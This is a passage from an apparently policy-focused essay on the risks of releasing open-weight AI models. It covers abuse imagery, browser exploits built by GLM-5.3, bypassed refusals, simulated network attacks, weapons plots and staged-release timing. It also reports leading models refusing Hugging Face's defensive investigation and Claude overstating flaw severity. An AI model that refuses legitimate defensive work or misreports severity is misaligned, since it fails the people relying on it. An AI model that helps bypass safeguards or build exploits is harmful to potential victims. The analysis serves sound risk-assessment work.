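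These counts cover only what the IWF's analysts found, so they could rise partly because the analysts looked in more places or received more reports. They also miss a great deal of material that offenders keep on offline devices or share over encrypted networks. Children's own reports give a second measure. In the first half of 2026, British children sent the Report Remove service 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those fakes may have been made with ordinary editing software.

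The evidence that offenders prefer open models is unusually direct. The IWF says such models "remain the tool of choice", partly because of the lack of moderation that Casper noted. Its analysts have seen offenders on dark-web forums warn each other against hosted models such as xAI's Grok Imagine, and some forums ban users who try them. The offenders fear that a host could keep their data and trace them, and the chance of an attempt being seen is enough to keep them off hosted models.

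However, people who discuss methods on dark-web forums are probably more careful than most offenders. In South Korea in 2024, people made and spread thousands of fake sexual images through Telegram networks, and more than 80% of those arrested were teenagers. Many such offenders presumably use whatever tool is easiest, including hosted apps that "undress" a photograph. The IWF has also found AI-generated abuse images on hosted chatbot services. If a host doesn't look for abuse, its users can keep trying as freely as they could with a downloaded model.

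Offenders also adapt open models and share the results. In December 2025, IWF analysts examined one dark-web forum that offered 202 custom models, some of which were made to generate images of identified abuse victims. One victim, whom the IWF calls Olivia, was abused between the ages of three and eight and is now in her twenties. Offenders have trained models on images of that abuse and offer these models as free downloads. No developer can recall them, so other people can keep making new images of her.

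Defenders have few ways to change the target. British authorities have urged parents to keep pictures of their children off social media or share them only with private groups. That makes it harder to imitate a particular child, but doesn't protect pictures that somebody has already copied. Britain has also made it a crime to adapt or distribute AI models designed to produce abuse material. The United States has no federal law that explicitly bans such models, and a district court there ruled that the constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated material. Such laws can deter people from sharing models and help the police prosecute those who do, but they don't make a private attempt any harder.

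Withholding the next image model would leave offenders with the models they already have, but it could delay improvements in realism and video. The IWF expects offenders to benefit as open models catch up with hosted ones, which experts estimate are several months ahead.

### Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox and Chrome

Someone building an attack on published software can also test each attempt on their own copy, which gives them quick feedback without consequences outside the computer. But the software's makers can change it.

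Mozilla publishes the code of a security fix for its Firefox browser before the fix reaches users. An attacker can study the code, work out which flaw it repairs and attack people who don't have the fix yet. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI measured how far an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, can get with this task before users receive the fix. The test covered all six versions of Firefox that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. For each version, the model could use only information that was public when Mozilla released that version.

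GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions, at a computing cost of about $1,000 each. It had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Each time, it built a web page that could steal a file without the visitor clicking on anything.

Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on Firefox to reach that price, including preliminary tests and the construction of a realistic offline environment. In the formula F + c/p for the average cost of a success, the preparation is part of F, the one-off cost, and the $1,000 is c/p. If F is $100,000, attacking a single version would cost $101,000. Firefox now has a new version every week, so attacking every version for a year would cost an average of about $2,900 per version. A criminal who bought a working set-up would start at a cost much closer to $1,000.

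Much of the retrying happened within each run. GLM-5.3 diagnosed crashes, dropped approaches that failed and tried others. An attacker can therefore benefit from many failed attempts without starting a new run, as the earlier evidence on long runs also suggested.

The six versions were not independent tests, so six successes do not show that an attack is nearly certain to work. The attacks on the most recent versions relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI told Mozilla about it, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, which Ament and colleagues expect to make further attacks of this kind more difficult. This one fix may have sharply reduced p for every attacker who depended on the flaw. But a criminal who found the flaw would have kept it secret and could have used it until somebody else reported it.

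Epoch AI paid for hosted access to GLM-5.3, so the experiment doesn't show that an attacker needs a private copy. The hosts did nothing to limit the researchers' attempts at this task, and neither they nor Z.ai, the model's developer, refused the work. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise, but they say their activity otherwise looked just like a real attack. Publishing the weights still matters, because an attacker blocked by one host can switch to a less careful one.

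The same approach failed against Google Chrome, even though the researchers spent around $100,000 on it. That would pay for about a hundred runs at $1,000 each. If a hundred independent runs all failed, p could still be as high as 3%, and a success would then cost about $34,000 on average, which a criminal group could afford. Ament and colleagues don't treat the failure as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a better model might succeed. GLM-5.3's earlier score on ExploitBench also suggests that it could exploit at least part of Chrome.

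### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

Anthropic's tests in September 2026 give a rough value of p for a related task. GLM-5.3 built working browser exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model, did so in 56. If Mythos Preview also made 410 attempts, the success rates are 12% and 14%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

At a 12% success rate, an attacker would need about eight attempts per success if every attempt were equally likely to work, but some flaws are probably much easier to exploit than others.

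Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3's refusals, and Fasano and colleagues got past them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Even at the 64% rate, an attacker would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, if the tries are independent.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if customers come to distrust open models, so these results need independent support. CAISI provides some, having assessed GLM-5.3 twelve days earlier as the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Epoch AI's experience with the refusals is also consistent with Anthropic's. Fasano and colleagues accept that the same abilities can help defenders.

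### Attacks on live networks

An attacker can build an exploit in private, but a failed attempt to use it on somebody else's network may set off an alarm, whichever model the attacker used.

The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the strongest result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, had solved none of Irregular's long scenarios.

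The "at least once" measure is fair for an attacker who can fail unnoticed, but it overstates the chances of one whose first failure exposes them. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts on a network, and defenders notice half of the failures and lock the attacker out for good. By the same formula as for closed accounts, the attacker has only an 18% chance of getting in, however many times they are prepared to try. Once locked out, only an attacker who doesn't mind which company they rob can start again elsewhere.

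### Disclosed flaws and exploited flaws

If easy repeated attempts were already causing much more harm, we would expect attackers to exploit more flaws. The best-known sign of change in October 2026 was a surge in disclosed flaws, which had made Nathan Lambert nervous about his own reassurances. Microsoft alone fixed more than 1,400 that month, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026). By mid-November, more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded worldwide for 2026, over twice the figure for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. Yet the share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026).

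Even if attackers exploit a steady share of disclosed flaws, the number they exploit rises as more are disclosed. A share of 1.4% comes to fewer than 700 flaws for the 2025 total and about 1,400 for a total of 100,000, so the number in criminal use would roughly double.

Even so, doubling the number of exploited flaws need not double the number of victims, because attackers who already have a reliable way into a common program may gain little from another. The surge also reflects much work by defenders, though users are safer only once they install the fixes.

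The exploitation rate for the newest flaws may still rise, because some attackers will use them months after disclosure. The rate also leaves out flaws that an attacker has found but nobody has recorded, which are the ones a patient person with a private model would most like to find. The figures so far are hard to reconcile with a sudden collapse of computer security, but they are compatible with a substantial increase in successful attacks.

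### Aum Shinrikyo's failures

In biology and chemistry, asking a model another question costs almost nothing, but testing the answer costs money. Each failed laboratory step uses up materials and time, and gives suppliers, neighbours or the police another chance to notice.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows how expensive those failures can be, and how many a rich group can survive. By one estimate it was worth about $1.5 billion in March 1995, and it was good at recruiting scientists and engineers. Its biological programme was the most extensive any non-state group had run, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. In the early 1990s, its members brewed anthrax and released it from an office building and from trucks near the Imperial Palace in Tokyo. The security news site OODA Loop reports that nobody was harmed because the mixture kept clogging the sprayers and the cult had unknowingly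 used a harmless strain.

The cult then turned to chemical weapons, and on 20 March 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground. The attack eventually killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) examines the cult's biological and chemical weapons programmes, drawing on interviews with leading members, some of them on death row. Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, explained the difference when he presented the study, saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas people with the right training can follow a chemical recipe. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), the study concluded that chemical weapons are more accessible to terrorists than biological ones.

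The cult's members saw that their anthrax had harmed nobody, but they couldn't work out why from that alone. A person in the same position today could ask a model for a hundred possible explanations, but would then need more laboratory work to find out which was true.

Failed attempts in the physical world do not always alert the authorities, so the first failure may not end a plot. Aum Shinrikyo released anthrax in the middle of Tokyo and remained free to attack the underground later. Police today may be more watchful, partly because of that case. Most groups also have far less money than the cult had, so a few failures might use up their funds even if nobody noticed.

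### Whether better advice saves laboratory attempts

A model doesn't have to make failures cheaper to be dangerous. If its advice is good, the person needs fewer physical attempts.

Suppose each laboratory attempt takes a month, costs $10,000 and has a 5% chance of success. A group then needs an average of twenty months and $200,000 to succeed. If advice doubles the chance to 10%, the averages fall to ten months and $100,000, which also leaves less time for somebody to notice the group. If each failure has a 5% chance of exposing the group, its chance of succeeding before exposure rises from 51% to 69%.

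This argument seems right, but the gain comes from the quality of the advice rather than the number of questions, so a hosted model gives the same gain whenever it answers. Private copies add to the danger because they can be made to answer questions a hosted model would refuse, and because nobody else sees the questions. If the weapons group in Yemen had asked a downloaded model about its failed rocket test, no company would have known.

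Experiments in real laboratories can test how much a model's advice helps beginners. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 people attempted laboratory tasks similar to the steps for producing a virus. The trial ran from June to August 2025. About half the participants could use leading language models, while the others had only the internet. Of those with the models, 5.2% completed all the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, a difference that chance can easily explain.

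The results for single tasks were slightly more favourable to the models. People who could use them did better on four of the five tasks. For example, 69% of people with the models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without, though even that difference fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

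In the example above, a factor of 1.4 would cut the average from twenty laboratory attempts to about fourteen. At the ends of the range, the average would be 27 attempts or fewer than eight. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but only weak evidence about whether they saved a determined person some failures. Those models are also well over a year old, and newer ones may give better advice. A terrorist might also persist for longer than a volunteer.

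A model could help a trained chemist less, in relative terms, than a beginner, since the chemist already knows how to follow a recipe. It might still help the chemist succeed for the first time, because a chemist can carry out advice that a beginner would bungle. Danzig's contrast suggests that the shortage in chemistry is of trained people and materials, which a model's weights do not provide.

### Efficiency or transformation in terrorism

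Most terrorists do not use germs or nerve agents. In *Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats* (CTC Sentinel, May 2026), Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin argue that AI will make some of what these terrorists do more efficient without transforming it. As an example of terrorists' preference for cheap, simple tools, they cite the Provisional IRA, an Irish paramilitary group that timed many of its bombs in the 1970s with a Swiss device that reminded motorists when their parking expired.

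They expect AI to help most with propaganda and research on targets, both of which terrorists could already do. They see much less evidence for new methods of attack. Al-Qaida put significant resources into chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s, but has not yet shown a serious ability to use them. No one has confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation, although political leaders have been warning of one since at least 2009.

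Recorded cases, including the plots that Adam Hadley's organisation has counted, show that terrorists use AI. Fighters from ISWAP, an Islamic State affiliate in West Africa, have asked AI systems how to use captured weapons and plan raids, according to Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning*. The group had lost many men in attacks with forces of about 200. One former member recalled that the group learned from analysis with AI to send smaller, better-coordinated units instead.

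In that case AI helped a group learn from physical failures, much as better advice could save a weapon-maker some laboratory work. This fits the prediction of Glazzard and colleagues, because commanders have always learned from defeats. The researchers who interviewed the fighters describe AI as a force multiplier for existing tactics. But greater efficiency can be more harmful than it sounds. If AI raised the success rate of simple plots from 10% to 12%, four more plots in every 200 would succeed on average, even though no single attack would look new. Broekaert and Clarke's analysis for the Hudson Institute similarly finds that AI only moderately worsens the more likely kinds of attack, but that small gains can compound over time.

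Counting plots doesn't show how much plotters gain from AI, because one who consulted a chatbot might have done just as well with a search engine. Jaswant Singh Chail talked to a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend about his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth. He was arrested at Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021 with a crossbow, a weapon he didn't need AI to choose.

Unlimited attempts let a plotter keep asking a model for a better plan, but the plotter usually gets only one chance to carry it out, since they are likely to be killed or arrested that day. Glazzard and colleagues cite an experiment in which models gave useful answers to plain requests almost as often as to requests that used tricks. Where that is true, a plotter also doesn't need many attempts to get past refusals.

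Privacy may matter more than retries. Glazzard and colleagues suggest that terrorists have been slow to adopt AI partly because they fear surveillance, and that using AI can give the authorities warning or evidence. A downloaded model removes that fear. If that fear has been an important deterrent, terrorists' past reluctance to use hosted AI is weak evidence of what they will do with private copies. But the warning from hosted models may be less useful than it seems. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, observes that companies store the conversations on their servers, but counterterrorism authorities have no mature legal framework for obtaining them.

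Glazzard and colleagues also object to planning around imagined catastrophes because it diverts money and attention from likelier threats. They note that fear of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction helped to justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003. One way to meet that objection is to make predictions that can be proved wrong. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) makes nine such predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack with AI might happen. It looks for causes in the mistakes of developers, distributors and governments, so it treats such an attack as something their choices could make more or less likely.

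Even falsifiable predictions can be hard to check. After an attack, investigators could ask a host for records of the attacker's requests. But if the attacker used a private copy of the model, they would have to recover the computer and hope it still held the conversations. They might learn which model the attacker used but never learn how many attempts failed before one worked.

### Ranking the fields

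The table ranks the six kinds of misuse by how much unlimited private attempts add to the harm and gives the main limit that remains once attempts are almost free.

| Rank | Misuse | Main remaining limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Making sexual abuse imagery | Hardly any |
| 2 | Building attacks on published software | The model's ability, and defenders' fixes |
| 3 | Breaking into live networks | Alarms, and the defenders' response |
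| 4 | Planning armed attacks | The attack itself, which most people can try only once |
| 5 | Making chemical weapons | Materials, training and secrecy |
| 6 | Making biological weapons | Hands-on skill, and slow feedback from failures |

The first place in the ranking is the most certain. Offenders say they avoid hosted models for fear of detection, and they do more harm with every success. The gap between second and third place depends on the attacker, because a criminal who can switch to a new victim after each alarm gains nearly as much from retrying on live networks as from working on an exploit in private. The order of the last three is a judgement based on little direct evidence.

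The table does not rank misuses by danger. A biological weapon could kill far more people than any other misuse listed, so a small rise in the chance that one laboratory attempt succeeds may matter more than a million free attempts at something else. For biology and chemistry, a developer learns more from testing how good a model's advice is than from counting how often a person could ask for it. For imagery and software, the number of attempts should be central to the assessment.

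The bottom of the ranking could also change. If companies ran experiments for remote customers, a failed laboratory step might cost little more than a fee, and feedback would come sooner. But the customer would have to hide the purpose of the work from the company, which could refuse the order, much as a model's host can refuse a request.

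## How much time a delay gives defenders, and whether they use it

Many people who disagree about open weights accept staged release as a compromise because it gives defenders time to prepare before the weights come out. How much this protects people depends on how soon someone else publishes an equally capable model and how much defenders fix before then.

### What each step teaches

Thinking Machines outlines a staged release with roughly the steps in the table. It stresses that the sequence need not end in publication.

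| Step | Who can use the model | What the developer and defenders can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted access | Chosen defenders and researchers | Which flaws the model can find, and how to fix them |
| Monitored public access | Anyone with an account | How people try to misuse the model |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Customers who train the model on their own data | What the model can do once people change it |
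| Published weights | Anyone with enough hardware | Very little about private use |

Vetted defenders get the model first so that they can repair their systems before attackers have it. Some can also fine-tune it for defence. The team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. Thinking Machines would also let vetted safety researchers examine the weights. It points out that researchers learned how shallow refusals are only because they could study open weights.

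Monitored public access shows how ordinary customers misuse a model, but much less about how careful offenders would. People who fear being watched, such as many makers of sexual abuse imagery, avoid hosted models and start using a model only after its weights are published. Hosted fine-tuning is the closest test of what publication would bring, because customers can change the model while the developer can still inspect their training data and switch the model off.

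Thinking Machines has not yet decided what evidence should stop a release from moving to the next step, though it plans to publish these conditions. Without them, a developer under commercial pressure can treat every step as passed. Some conditions seem fairly easy to write. A developer could stay at vetted access while defenders find serious flaws much faster than anyone fixes them. It could stay at monitored access if its filters block many dangerous requests, because a downloaded copy would answer them. It could keep the weights private if a fine-tuned copy crosses its danger threshold.

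The steps also have to last long enough for someone to check the results. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026 and said it had reduced the model's offensive hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the weights by 4 November, and the company met that deadline. On 8 December AISI reported that the model matched Claude Mythos 5 in three simulated attacks. The model might have done even better without Moonshot's changes, but eleven days of hosted access did not give outsiders enough time to find out how much hacking ability remained.

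### How far open models lag

To measure lag, testers give an open-weight model a set of tasks and find the first leading closed model to reach a similar score. The lag is the time between the two models' releases.

For its July 2026 estimate, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. A data analyst with little security knowledge could do the easiest, while the hardest usually require someone with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months before it. On simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before it. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks.

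| Who measured, and when | Open-weight models | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | Several | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Average of the leading models | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average of the leading models | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
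| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking, on simulated networks | About 4.5 months |

The October figure for hacking comes from Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI had estimated a lag of only three to four months in general ability, so by its measures open models are further behind in hacking. CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, which it judged to be about four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall.

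Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. A model can do well at short exercises and stall in a long attack, and AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or couldn't keep a long plan going. The choice of model also matters. Kimi K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2 and got further through a simulated network, but it failed all of a set of 41 tasks on which the best closed models succeeded about half the time.

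AISI probably underestimated open models slightly, which made the lag look longer, because it ran them on other companies' servers and did not tune its tools to them. If developers train their models to do well on public tests, those tests will make the lag look shorter than it is.

The length of the delay depends on which release date is used. Kimi K3.1 Pro was released as a hosted model about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and its weights followed eleven days later. For unobserved retries, the relevant date is when people could download the weights.

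### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5

AISI's December test used three new simulated networks with stronger security than The Last Ones, the network it used in earlier tests. Faisal reports the results.

| Network | What the attacker faces | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | A small company with antivirus software on every machine; the attacker starts inside | 3 of 10 runs | 2 of 10 runs |
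| Doing Life Advanced | Patched machines and restricted accounts; the attacker starts outside, with one vulnerable website to aim at | 1 of 10 runs | 0 of 10 runs |
| Zero Energy | A well-secured network with no known way in | 0 of 12 runs | 0 of 12 runs |

On the 23-step Doing Life, Kimi K3.1 Pro reached step 20 on average and Mythos 5 reached step 19. Each successful Kimi run cost about $42, close to the price of a run with the weaker GLM-5.2 in July. If failed runs cost the same, the estimated cost per success rises from the earlier $140 on Doing Life to $420 on the advanced version. The true figures may be higher, because a failed run can continue to the 200-million-token limit.

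These samples are too small to show which model is better. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, and two in ten with anywhere from 3% to 56%. Twelve failures on Zero Energy also don't prove that Kimi K3.1 Pro can never complete it. A model with a 20% chance of success on each run would fail twelve times in a row about 7% of the time, and someone with a private copy could continue to a hundred runs.

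The networks also had no defenders, human or automated, and the testers had planted a way through both versions of Doing Life. AISI had to switch off Mythos 5's safeguards for the test, but it tested Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offered it to customers, and Kimi refused nothing. The two models are about equal in ability, but an attacker could get it far more easily from Kimi.

AISI concluded that the lag between closed and open-weight models had broadly held. But closed models improved so much in the spring of 2026 that trailing them by the same amount of time now means having much more dangerous abilities. AISI expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027. AISI found that one of those closed models, GPT-6 Astra, could break into Zero Energy even though nobody had planted a route.

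### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

In 2026 two developers delayed access to models that were unusually good at hacking, which gives some evidence of how defenders use the extra time. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it only to selected defenders in Project Glasswing. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues regard as similarly capable, in late August. The defenders therefore had a head start of a little under five months over people with private copies of GLM-5.3.

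Members of the project found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, and some large companies fixed theirs quickly. Anthropic reported in May that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic has an incentive to advertise such results, but Microsoft's record number of fixes in October also suggests that well-staffed companies can use these tools.

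The response is much slower for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and keeps a public tally of the findings. The table shows their status on 2 November, according to Anthropic (2026).

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
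| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including 3,225 without an outside check | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Human labour is the main limit on how quickly flaws are fixed. Anthropic pays six security firms to reproduce the findings, and says it and those firms have confirmed many flaws they have not yet had the capacity to report. Once a flaw is reported, maintainers have to write and release a fix, and users have to install it. A flaw counts as patched in the table even if hardly anyone has installed the update.

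By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97, according to a notice quoted by the security site Openwall (2026). Over the next 164 days, maintainers patched another 532, or about three a day. At that pace, patching the remaining 4,458 would take almost four years, even if nobody reported another flaw.

Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May. More than five months later, maintainers had made 629 patches, enough to fix at most 39% of those flaws. The share was probably lower, because some patches went to newer reports. For this software, fixing half of the flaws that defenders find seems to take longer than the four to seven months by which open models trailed closed ones.

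That comparison is imprecise. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the company later removed duplicates from its totals, so the May figure may be too high and the share fixed somewhat too low. Maintainers may also have fixed the most dangerous flaws first.

Garrity's (2026) analysis for the security firm VulnCheck, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, is more critical. Garrity went through Anthropic's ledger, which lists each finding separately, around the end of August, when open-weight attackers were about to catch up. He counted 202 flaws marked as fixed and 2,096 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so maintainers had fixed about 9% of the two groups combined. Anthropic had also withdrawn 245 findings, more than maintainers had fixed, which made Garrity doubt Anthropic's claim that over 91% of the checked findings were real flaws.

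In its own summary at the time, Anthropic claimed 421 fixed flaws, about twice as many as the ledger listed. Anthropic hides most details of a flaw until its disclosure period ends, which might explain part of the difference. On either count, maintainers had fixed only a few hundred of these flaws before the head start ended.

Garrity also found that Claude tends to exaggerate the severity of flaws. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer rated, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The unfixed flaws are therefore probably less dangerous on average than Anthropic's early announcements implied, and a maintainer with little time may be right not to fix some of them.

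### Z.ai's two weeks

Z.ai's delay was far shorter. For two weeks in August, only selected partners could use GLM-5.3 while the company tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Z.ai also offered to have a GLM model scan open-source projects for their maintainers, Axios reported.

On the day it announced the two-week delay, Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high severity, including some in the Linux kernel. The models found these flaws before the delay began, and the figure does not show how many were fixed. If maintainers fixed the flaws Z.ai reported as fast as those Anthropic reported, they would have patched about 45 in the two weeks.

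The delay also did little to improve GLM-5.3's safeguards. A month after the weights came out, Anthropic's testers still got past the model's refusals most of the time. Two weeks is long enough to warn people and fix a few urgent flaws in widely used programs, but not to prepare the many organisations that install updates slowly.

### Which targets improve during a delay

A published model's weights stay the same, while some of the systems it could be used to attack change. Once a company fixes a flaw and its customers install the fix, an attacker can no longer break in through that flaw, however many times they retry in private. On a machine that nobody updates, the chance of breaking in stays the same, and the attacker can keep trying for years.

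Suppose defenders learn about a flaw that a model can exploit on every machine of some kind. A share f of the machines will never receive a fix. Of the others, half of those still vulnerable receive it every h months. After t months, the share that the model can still attack is:

share still vulnerable = f + (1 − f) × 2^(−t/h)

The table uses invented values to compare a web browser with hospital equipment.

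| Target | Never fixed (f) | Time for half the rest (h) | Vulnerable after two weeks | After six months | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser | 2% | 1 month | 71% | 4% | 2% |
| Hospital equipment | 50% | 12 months | 99% | 85% | 52% |

A six-month delay would protect nearly all the browser's users but few of the hospitals. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI similarly says in The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The formula also counts time only from when defenders learn of the flaw, so if nobody uses the delay to look for flaws, every machine is as vulnerable at the end as at the beginning.

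New versions of a program bring new flaws, and an old model may be able to find some of them. Maintainers can find and fix these flaws first by searching each version with a newer model before releasing it. Unless someone improves a published model with further training, it therefore becomes much less useful for attacking organisations that keep their software up to date. It remains far more useful against organisations that don't.

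Publishing a fix can help attackers find the flaw, as Epoch AI's experiment with Firefox showed. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep security fixes private until they are ready to send them to users. Otherwise, if a delay produces thousands of fixes, attackers can use them to find flaws, and anyone who is slow to update may end up worse off.

Nobody can update the human body in this way. A new vaccine usually takes far longer than six months to develop and distribute, and it protects against one disease. A biological danger that remains after a six-month delay may well remain after six years. A delay can still help if people use it to strengthen other defences, for example by getting more DNA suppliers to screen their orders, but there is no tally like Project Glasswing's to show whether that is happening.

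Defenders have almost nothing to repair in the case of sexual abuse imagery. A delay postpones the harm, which matters to the children whom offenders would have targeted in those months, but it does not make the model less harmful once released. The argument for a temporary delay is therefore strongest for software that updates itself. In biology, a developer would need a reason to believe that the danger will be smaller when the delay ends. Otherwise, it has as much reason to withhold the weights then as it had at the start.

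### When a rival publishes first

One developer's delay gains little if another publishes an equally capable model. Within a month of Project Glasswing's launch, OpenAI had a model with results similar to those of Mythos Preview, the first model to complete The Last Ones. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten runs, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected.

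GPT-5.5 ended Anthropic's lead, but it was a closed model, so OpenAI could still monitor its users, refuse their requests and close their accounts. Attackers couldn't get a private copy of a model that capable, and retry unobserved, until GLM-5.3 came out almost four months later.

Z.ai's own choice had a more limited effect. If it had never published GLM-5.3, attackers could still have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, about ten weeks after they got GLM-5.3. Ament and colleagues thought, based on early test scores, that Kimi might be better at exploiting software. Withholding GLM-5.3 for good would have given defenders about ten more weeks, enough time for roughly 220 more open-source patches at the earlier pace. They could have gained more time if Z.ai's restraint had persuaded Moonshot to delay Kimi too.

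An article in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommends that governments concentrate on tightening security instead. The battle may well be unwinnable in the long run. But tightening security takes time, and delaying bad actors' access is one of the few ways to provide that time, so the two policies work better together than the article suggests.

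Closed developers may also be able to lengthen the lag. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 was poor at exploiting software because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests. Anyone who trained a model on Claude's answers would have collected few examples of that skill. If so, a closed developer's safeguards protect people from later open models as well as from its own customers. That protection won't last long if open developers can teach their models the skill themselves, as Z.ai did when it trained GLM-5.3 on practice hacking tasks.

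### Defenders without access

Restricted access also shuts out defenders, which was Joshua Saxe's complaint about Mythos. Hugging Face had a similar problem after OpenAI's models broke into its systems. It wanted AI to help investigate, but the leading American models refused because of their safeguards, so it used GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than most defenders.

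A host could answer much of this complaint by admitting more defenders and relaxing its filters for them. It could also do the searching for them, as Z.ai offered to do for open-source maintainers, who would then need neither the weights nor an account. Neither measure would help a defender whom the host mistakenly refuses during an emergency, and that defender would find a downloaded model hard to replace.

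Wider access would not by itself clear the backlog, though. Claude had found 37,966 possible flaws by November, and people had checked only a sixth of them. More defenders searching the same projects would mostly add to the backlog unless they also wrote fixes. A longer delay would help only slowly, since maintainers patch about 100 flaws a month at the 2026 pace. If Anthropic and others had paid for enough people to double that pace from 22 May, maintainers would have fixed over 500 more flaws by November without any further delay.
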